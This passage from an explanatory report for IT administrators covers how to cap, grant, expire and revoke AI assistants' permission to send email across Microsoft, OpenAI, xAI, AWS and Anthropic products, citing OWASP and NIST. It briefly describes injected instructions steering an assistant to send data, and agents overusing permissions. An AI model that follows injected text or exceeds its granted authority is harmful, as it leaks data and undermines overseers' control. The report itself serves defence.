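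Microsoft's older data policies sort connectors into three groups called Business, Non-business and Blocked. Automations can't combine connectors from different groups, so customer records in the Business group can't flow to a private mail service in the Non-business group. According to Microsoft's *Manage data policies*, new connectors go into the Non-business group unless an administrator changes the default, and Microsoft recommends keeping that default. A new connector therefore can't receive the most sensitive data, but automations can use it to send everything else. If the company's mail and customer files are both in the Business group, the policy lets an automation send those files by mail.

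The administrator can change the default group to Blocked. But some connectors can't be blocked under the older policies, and new connectors of this kind go into the Non-business group regardless of the default.

The older policies do set a limit that individual environments can't loosen. A policy for a single environment can't override a company-wide one, and people who administer only one environment can't edit the company-wide policy. According to Microsoft's guidance on agents, a policy applied to all environments automatically covers new ones. If the policy excludes test environments, as in Microsoft's walkthrough, an automation that an employee builds there can combine any connectors.

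Microsoft announced in June 2026 that its advanced connector policies were generally available. They replace the three groups with a list of permitted connectors and actions. According to the notice reproduced by itelio, an IT services company, the policies block everything not on the list, including new connectors, until an administrator allows it. An administrator can also permit a connector but block particular actions, so the fleet-wide rule could let automations read mail through a connector without letting them send it. The software checks the list when someone builds an automation and again when the automation runs.

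New automations may still be able to send messages under this policy. It has no effect until an administrator activates it, and it covers only connectors that Microsoft has certified. Custom connectors and general web requests still need the older policies. *Control 1.4*, a third-party guide written for the preview version, shows Office 365 already on the list, which is supposed to start empty. Office 365 includes Outlook mail, so the administrator should check whether the initial list permits sending.

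The newer policies are also less clearly a ceiling. According to the trade publication SAPinsider, each environment has at most one such policy, either inherited from a group of environments or set directly. Policies from several levels therefore don't combine to restrict an environment, and anyone who can set its policy directly may be able to set the whole limit. The older policies have the right structure but historically couldn't block core connectors such as SharePoint, while Microsoft says the newer ones can block any connector. Running both together, as Microsoft recommends during the transition, would give the example company the older policies' structure and the newer ones' broader blocking.

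It should first check that the newer policies are available to it. An update now at the top of the notice on itelio's site says that the feature "has been disabled" and that a new date will follow, which conflicts with Microsoft's announcement.

### OpenAI, xAI and AWS

According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new apps are generally off for ChatGPT Enterprise customers until an administrator enables them, but apps are on by default for ChatGPT Business. When the supplier of an enabled app adds actions, the administrator can have ChatGPT enable all of them, only those that read, or none. Enabling none fits the fleet-wide rule best, because a reading action can also pass data to an outsider. This setting covers only future actions, so the administrator has to review the existing ones separately.

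The same guide says that the permissions determining when ChatGPT asks for approval apply to conversations. The person who builds a workspace agent sets that agent's own controls. So even if the administrator has chosen "Always ask" for the whole workspace, she shouldn't assume that a scheduled agent will ask for approval.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes something closer to an upper limit on what every agent can do. Administrators decide which apps and actions are available in the workspace and can limit the values those actions accept. Builders can then add limits for a single agent, such as restricting an email action to recipients at one domain, in OpenAI's example. If an administrator can set the same limit for the whole workspace, no new agent could use that action to email anyone outside that domain, whatever its builder chose. The two guides aren't entirely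 consistent about how far workspace settings bind agents, so she should test this with an agent of her own.

Grok Bot has one default that closely resembles the fleet-wide rule. Its Agent Email feature, which gives Bots their own email addresses, is off until an administrator enables it, and until then members' Bots have no tools for using such an address. If the administrator turns it off again, routines that depend on it stop. The switch doesn't cover a salesperson's connected mail account, which falls under the team's connector policy. That policy allows or blocks each connector for everyone, and every Bot a member runs can use any permitted connector. An administrator therefore can't make an exception for one Bot if the user's other Bots share its connectors and computer. xAI recommends a separate user account for work that needs its own credentials.

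xAI lets large customers create groups within a team, each with its own settings. Apart from the network policy, these settings "only widen" what the team allows, and someone who belongs to several groups gets the most permissive result. If the sales group has Agent Email, a new member of that group gets it too, even if the team has it switched off. A group can also exempt its members from the team's requirement to use Auto Review. That requirement is off by default, and without it, shared Bots run without review in chats where nobody can answer an approval request.

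The network policy is the exception. An administrator can lock it for the whole team, and a member of several groups gets the most restrictive of their policies. She should use a list of permitted sites, since xAI says its list of blocked sites isn't a security boundary. She also has to extend the policy to connected apps, which it doesn't cover by default. These controls are available only on the Enterprise plan.

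Cloud computing has had organisation-wide ceilings for much longer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage, introduced service control policies in 2017. A company arranges its AWS accounts in a hierarchy and attaches policies to the whole organisation, a branch or one account. These policies do not grant any permissions. An action succeeds only if both the account's own permissions and the policies at every level above the account allow it, which is the formula for E(a). A new account comes under its branch's limits as soon as it joins.

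AWS also shows that a ceiling needs careful setup. Its initial policy allows everything, so it sets no limit until somebody replaces it or adds a prohibition. The policies also don't restrict the account that manages the organisation, so any automation that runs there is outside the ceiling, just as an AI agent would be if it used an administrator's login.

| Control | A new tool or connector is | Can a lower level widen the limit? | Smallest unit for an exception |
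|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, older policies | Usable, but separate from Business data | No | An environment |
| Microsoft, advanced connector policies | Blocked | Possibly, if someone can set the environment's own policy | An environment |
| OpenAI, Enterprise plan | Generally off for apps; the administrator chooses for actions | Builders can waive approvals, but apparently not workspace limits | A role, which covers people and not one agent |
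| xAI, Enterprise plan | Available to every Bot once the team permits the connector | Yes, except for a locked network policy | A group or a separate user account |
| AWS service control policies | Allowed, unless the company keeps a list of permitted services | No | A named role, which one program can have to itself |

None of the three AI products offers the complete rule as a single setting. On Power Platform, the company can come close by putting its three exempt automations in their own environment and blocking sending everywhere else. With the other two products, the company will probably need to withhold sending credentials from all automations and give them only to a small mail program that checks the list of exceptions.

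### Introducing the rule

The administrator starts with an inventory of what each automation can send, which may be more than it has sent so far. Since June 2026, a preview feature in Power Platform has listed the connectors and operations that every app, workflow and agent uses. OpenAI gives Enterprise customers access to the full configuration of every workspace agent. In Grok Bot, an administrator can list every Bot on the team but can't open those their owners haven't shared. None of these lists will include a script that an employee runs on her own laptop, so the administrator should also check the mail server to see which programs have sent mail in the past few months.

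She can enforce the rule for new automations right away, because nobody relies on them yet. For the existing forty, it's safer to start with a trial in which the software lets messages through but records which ones it would have refused. The trial should include the end of a month, when invoices and reports go out, and she should set its last day in advance so that it doesn't become permanent. To judge whether a message was necessary, she needs a log that shows recipients. Grok Bot's Action Recording, for example, stores which tools a Bot called but not the arguments or the message, so she would have to get the recipients from the mail server.

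The trial will show which automations need exceptions. Each exception should list the automation's identifier, what it may send and to whom, the employee responsible for it, and its end date. That employee should get a warning well before the end date, especially for something like the cold-store alarm. People also need an easy way to request an exception, or they will connect a personal account instead. Pentyala (2026) describes a Microsoft tool called Power Shield, in which employees request a connector through a form. If an administrator approves the request, the tool creates a policy with a limited scope. The administrator then doesn't have to edit a company-wide policy by hand, which could open the connector to everyone.

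When she switches to enforcement, some automations may stop completely. According to Microsoft's *Data policies*, Power Platform suspends any app, workflow or agent that violates a new policy. A nightly stock report that also emails a supplier would therefore produce no report. The trial gives her a list of such cases, so their owners can replace the sending step with one that creates a draft before she switches. Enforcement usually takes less than an hour to reach everything, but it can take up to 24 hours in the largest organisations, so a test in the first few minutes could give a misleading result.

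She then creates a test automation that must fail to send. The automation in her earlier test for inherited routes had no permissions of its own, but this one should have every permission an ordinary employee can give it, because the ceiling is supposed to hold whatever the creator grants. Using an employee's account rather than her own, she makes one version from scratch and another by copying the order-confirmation automation. Each version tries to send a harmless fixed text to an outside address she controls, by email, calendar invitation and shared link. As in her tests of other limits, a small program should make these calls rather than the model.

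To confirm that the rule blocked a message, administrators need to find the refusal in the enforcement point's log and see an excepted automation send successfully at about the same time. A missing message isn't enough evidence, because the mail server may have been down. OpenAI similarly advises administrators to test one permitted and one restricted item after changing a policy. Such tests are necessary because, in OpenAI's settings, an empty list of allowed shared drives in Google Drive blocks all of them, but an empty list of allowed email domains for connecting accounts permits every domain.

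The tests should run every night and after each supplier's update. If a test message arrives, the software should alert the administrator and suspend sending for every automation except the cold-store alarm. The administrator can then look for the route the message took before a real message takes it.

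## When should an assistant be allowed to send, and how is that permission withdrawn?

Fail-safe defaults keep an assistant from sending messages until someone permits it. An administrator can limit that permission to approved messages, certain recipients or fixed wording, and can set it to expire after an hour or a week.

Suppose the example company's sales assistant has been writing drafts for some months, and the staff are tired of pressing "send" on routine answers.

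### From drafts to free sending

| Step | What the assistant can do | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Write a message that a salesperson sends herself | Mistakes she doesn't notice in the text, the recipient or the attachment |
| Approval of each message | Send once a person has approved | The same mistakes, and messages that faulty software sends without approval |
| Known recipients only | Send to listed addresses without approval | A wrong price or attachment, or a message meant for a different customer on the list |
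| Message templates | Send fixed text with a few fields that the software fills in | The right text at the wrong time, or with a wrong value from the company's records |
| Daily limit | Send anything to anyone, up to a set number | Any error at all until the assistant reaches the limit |
| Unrestricted | Send anything to anyone | Every error |

The ordering is only approximate. A recipient list restricts who gets a message, a template restricts what it contains, and a daily limit restricts how many go out, so a company can combine them. The company's order confirmations already combine a template with a recipient taken from the order, so very little can go wrong.

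Drafts and approvals look alike to the salesperson, but the assistant needs different credentials for them. If she sends the draft herself, the assistant's credential doesn't have to permit sending, at least on Microsoft 365. If the software sends the message after she clicks "approve", the credential must permit sending, and only the software's check prevents a message from going out without her approval. Each approval should therefore cover only the exact recipient, text and attachments she approved, and lapse if any of them changes. RunAgents (2026), the documentation of a platform for controlling agents, describes a similar option, in which an operator approves "one exact blocked action".

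The company also has to decide who may approve an assistant's actions. In the workplace chat product Mattermost, only the person who started the conversation can approve or reject an agent's pending tool call, and the server checks her identity when she clicks. According to Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling*, even an administrator can't approve for her. This prevents a colleague from approving a message he knows nothing about. But it also prevents a second person from approving contracts, and a request may wait until she is back from holiday.

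A daily limit reduces the damage from a runaway automation but doesn't prevent the first bad message, and one message to one recipient is enough to leak a contract. If the assistant normally sends 200 messages a day and the limit is 250, an attacker can send 50 on a normal day and nearly 250 on a Sunday, when the assistant sends few of its own. The software should count recipients instead of messages, because one email can BCC 300 people.

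### What a recipient list saves and what it misses

The following numbers are illustrative. The company sends 200 messages a day through the assistant, and 90% go to known recipients. If a person approves every message, she handles 200 approvals a day. If only messages to unknown recipients need approval, she handles

200 × (1 − 0.9) = 20

At one minute each, her daily work falls from three hours and twenty minutes to twenty minutes.

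The list works well for stopping messages to unknown recipients. If a stranger's email makes the assistant address a contract to an unfamiliar account, the message waits for approval. But if a known customer asks for a copy of her quote and the assistant attaches another customer's contract, the software sends the contract immediately because her address is on the list.

Limiting the assistant to files from that customer's record, as in the administrator's permission set, would prevent this mistake. It wouldn't stop the assistant from attaching last year's quote, or a salesperson's note in the same folder about how far the price could drop. It also wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over the customer's mailbox, because the address would still be on the list.

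Requiring fewer approvals therefore gives the reviewer fewer chances to catch mistakes. Suppose 1% of the 200 daily messages contain a serious mistake, or two a day, and mistakes are equally common for known and unknown recipients. A reviewer who sees every message and catches half the mistakes lets one through each day. With the list, she sees only 20 messages, so 1.8 mistakes a day go out unreviewed and she misses another 0.1, for a total of 1.9.

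That comparison assumes that she reads 200 messages as carefully as 20. If 200 approvals a day tired her so much that she caught only 5% of mistakes, as tired testers did in Anthropic's study, she would also let through 1.9 mistakes a day. The list would then save three hours without letting any more mistakes through.

The administrator can restore some of the lost review by also requiring approval for every message with an attachment. If 30 of the 180 messages to known recipients have one, approvals rise from 20 to 50, which is still a quarter of the original number. A reviewer could then catch a wrong contract before it is sent, but a wrong price in the text of a message without an attachment would still go out.

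She should also define "known" as an address that a person entered in the customer records. If it includes anyone who has written to the sales mailbox, a stranger can get onto the list by sending one email. The assistant must not be able to edit those records.

### When to move up a step

The administrator can use the months of drafting as evidence for this decision. The software can compare each draft with the message the salesperson sent, and the administrator can mark which corrections were serious. An assistant may be ready to send some messages if its drafts only need a different greeting, but not if it occasionally quotes the wrong customer's price.

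Suppose the administrator wants at most one serious mistake a week in the 180 daily messages to known recipients. In a five-day week, that is one in 900. If n carefully checked drafts contain no serious mistake, the true rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. She therefore needs about 2,700 clean drafts, or three weeks' worth. If one serious mistake turns up, she needs about 4,300 drafts in total.

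Like the results of any trial under ordinary conditions, this evidence is limited because an attacker's email may not have arrived during those weeks. It also doesn't apply to a new model or tool, so after a change to either, the assistant should go back to writing only drafts until someone has checked another batch.

The assistant can have different levels of permission for different kinds of message. A reply giving a known customer a delivery date is a good candidate for automatic sending, since a second email can usually correct a mistake. A person should remain responsible for sending contracts, even if the assistant has never attached the wrong one. It is hard to think of a job at this company that needs unrestricted sending.

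### Grants that expire

A company can let an assistant send messages for a single task without permanently raising its permissions. If the assistant has to tell 60 customers this afternoon that a delivery is delayed, the administrator can let it send one fixed message to those 60 addresses until six o'clock. Engineers call this a just-in-time grant because the permission is issued when it is needed.

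RunAgents lets an operator approve a blocked action once, for the rest of the current run, or for a limited window. Approval for the run saves the operator from approving the same action again after a technical failure. Approval for a window covers matching actions by the same user, agent and tool, so a company should check whether the recipient must match too. If not, approving an email to one customer could also permit emails to others until the window closes. An assistant that reads an injected instruction during that time could use the same permission to follow it.

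Anthropic puts two time limits on approvals for computer use in Claude Code, where the agent operates other programs on the user's screen. According to Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes*, since a December 2026 update an approval ends after two hours without use, and after 24 hours even if it is still being used. Automations need both limits, because a routine that runs every hour would never reach the first, and without the second its permission would never expire.

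Anthropic also plans just-in-time grants for Claude Tag, its shared agent for Slack. According to its June post *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), these grants would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. In July, Tenable still listed the feature as planned.

It apparently hadn't shipped by late November. Anthropic's *Release notes* up to 12 November don't announce it, although an entry from 5 November mentions "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers without explaining them. The late-November version of Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* describes only standing access settings and says Claude Tag is still in public beta. An administrator who wants to grant temporary access in Claude Tag has to add it by hand and remember to remove it.

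### Withdrawing permission at the credential

An administrator can withdraw permission in the agent's settings or at the service that accepts its credential, and should do both. Changing the settings stops the agent's software from offering or running "send mail", but a forgotten copy of the credential elsewhere would still work. If the administrator revokes the credential at the mail server, the server rejects messages sent with it from any program.

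Permission to send email through the Microsoft 365 connector for Claude is controlled in two places, Microsoft's settings and Claude's. The connector gained tools for sending email in July 2026, and Anthropic says members can't use them until a Microsoft administrator consents to the wider permissions and an administrator enables the tools for the organisation. Turning the tools off in Claude should stop Claude from sending, but the company should also withdraw the consent in Microsoft's settings so that the connection doesn't keep an unused permission.

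Changes to an agent's settings may not affect work already in progress. Anthropic says that when an administrator removes a bundle of connections from a Slack channel, the change takes full effect only in new threads. A running thread keeps the skills, plugins and custom instructions it started with. In an emergency, the administrator should therefore revoke the credential first.

Anthropic's design makes withdrawing permission fairly simple in shared channels. Claude has its own accounts there, and Anthropic says that revoking the channel's identity ends Claude's access everywhere that identity was used, so the administrator doesn't have to search through dozens of employees' accounts. But in a direct message, Claude works through the employee's own account and connectors. If a salesperson has connected her mailbox for direct messages, revoking the channel's identity won't end Claude's access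 to it.

Revoking a whole identity also stops the useful work done under it. *Securing Claude Tag*, a guide from the security company Pluto Security, recommends separate connections for reading and writing. With these, the example company could stop the sales assistant from sending while still letting it read the mailbox and prepare answers. The cold-store alarm should have its own credential so that nobody switches it off by accident.

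Withdrawing permission may also take time. Many services use a short-lived token to authorize requests and a longer-lived one to renew it. Cancelling only the longer-lived token prevents renewal, but a short-lived token already issued may work until it expires. Some services issue short-lived tokens that last five minutes and others allow about an hour, and five minutes is clearly better for an assistant that can send contracts.

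Finally, the administrator should look for anything the assistant set up while it had permission. A mail server may still deliver a message scheduled for Monday, a forwarding filter may keep running, and a shared link may stay open. She can then use a small program to try sending a harmless message with the old credential, and check that the mail server refuses it.

### Comparing authority granted with authority used

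Permissions tend to accumulate unless someone withdraws them, so the administrator needs to review them regularly. For each automation, she compares the actions it is allowed to take with the actions it took during the period to find the permissions it didn't use. Suppose that in three months the sales assistant read the price lists 3,000 times and contracts six times, and never used its permission to create calendar invitations. She can remove the calendar permission and replace standing access to contracts with access granted for each task.

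The list of uses should come from logs outside the agent. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, these logs in Claude Tag include each connected service's own, though a shared account doesn't by itself identify who made a request. A company that uses one account for several automations will also struggle to tell which one needed a permission.

The list of grants has to include access the administrator never added. By default, a new Claude Tag environment can reach a set of software sites that developers use. Claude can also search the web through Anthropic's servers, and the proxy rules that restrict its other web requests don't apply to those searches. Search terms could contain a customer's name, so the review should cover searches too.

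Tenable advises companies to review which credentials each bundle holds, where it applies, and who can direct Claude there, and to consider all three together. An unchanged set of permissions can become much riskier when thirty more people join the channel.

Usage alone doesn't show whether a permission is necessary. The cold-store alarm may send nothing all winter and still be essential, and frequent use may only be frequent overreach, as in the OVERACT experiment. The employee responsible for the automation has to explain what each permission is for.

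Independent figures from 2025 or 2026 on how much of their authority companies' agents leave unused are hard to find. The closest evidence is probably the MiniScope study, which found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for a set of operations of which 36% were unnecessary for its advertised tools. But this measures what one connector requested, not what companies' agents use. A company's own logs are a better guide than an average from a firm that sells permission reviews.

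### What OWASP and NIST ask for

The 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists "excessive agency" as a risk and divides it into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In one example, an assistant only needs to summarise a user's email but can also send messages, and an injected instruction exploits that ability. OWASP recommends a tool that can only read mail, a read-only credential, or a person who reviews each message and presses "send". It also suggests a rate limit to reduce the damage.

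OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, extends this advice to agents that plan and act over many steps. It recommends that companies give agents only the autonomy they need, a principle it calls "least agency", and use short-lived permissions limited to one task.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still seeking public comments on a possible project when it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Its questions include how to establish least privilege for an agent when its "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed", how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them.

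In the paper, NIST also asks how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources, since the answer may be more sensitive than any of them. A list of permissions can miss this problem. At the example company, a salesperson might be allowed to see each quote but not a table of every customer's discount.

NIST's proposed project focuses on identity, meaning how a service can tell an agent from a person and know whom the agent is acting for. NIST is considering existing standards, including OAuth and a system for creating and revoking accounts across many services at once. It intends to produce a guide with a working example built from commercial products. The first phase would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help a company decide how to treat a customer's agent that writes to its sales mailbox.

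The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to its co-author Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November conference session. The announcement still described the project as planned.

OWASP cannot require anyone to follow its guidance, and NIST plans to publish a practice guide, not a regulation, but a customer could make either one compulsory through a contract. OWASP's guidance is more useful to an administrator choosing settings now, while NIST's work may eventually make it easier for different companies' systems to recognise the same agent and revoke its access. Neither gives a threshold for when an assistant should be allowed to send messages.

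### Do tight limits make the assistant useless?

An assistant that has to ask before every step can take more time than it saves. Anthropic reports from its own use that Claude Tag becomes more valuable with each system a company connects, because Claude can combine information from all of them. It says the teams that get the most from Claude grant generous access at the start and reduce it later. Another Anthropic product, Claude Science, has a mode that uses connectors without asking about every step, and this mode is on by default.

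Anthropic sells these products, but the argument is reasonable, particularly for reading. Its example of a useful answer combines a Slack thread, a document, a support ticket and figures from a database, and none of that requires sending anything outside the team. The example company can give an assistant broad access to ordinary files and still withhold permission to email customers. The post also offers more cautious advice, which is to begin in a few channels, read the log and extend access "one deliberate grant at a time". That suits sending much better than generous access from the start, because reducing access later doesn't recall messages already sent.

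Limits on sending also create work and delays. In the illustration, approving 200 messages took more than three hours a day, and customers may wait overnight for answers that the assistant wrote in seconds. If the administrator never lets the assistant do more than draft, whatever the evidence shows, the company will lose much of the benefit it paid for. Permission limited to known recipients, templates or a set period removes most of the approval work without giving the assistant unrestricted permission to send.

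The other worry is that frustrated staff will turn to tools the company hasn't approved. A salesperson who can't get routine replies out might connect her mailbox to a personal AI assistant, which would then have broader access than the company's own and none of its limits. This is plausible and would defeat the purpose of the rule. But it is hard to find good evidence that limits on sending cause this, and people also adopt unapproved tools because they are familiar or better.

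The company can watch for the problem without settling the question in general. Google and Microsoft let administrators see which outside apps employees have connected to their accounts. If new connections increase after the rule takes effect, the administrator should ask the employees who made them what they were trying to do. Blocking the apps protects the mailboxes, but staff will probably look for another workaround unless she also gives them an approved way to do the work. She should also track how long people wait for an exception, since a salesperson with a customer on the phone won't wait three days for permission to send a delivery date.
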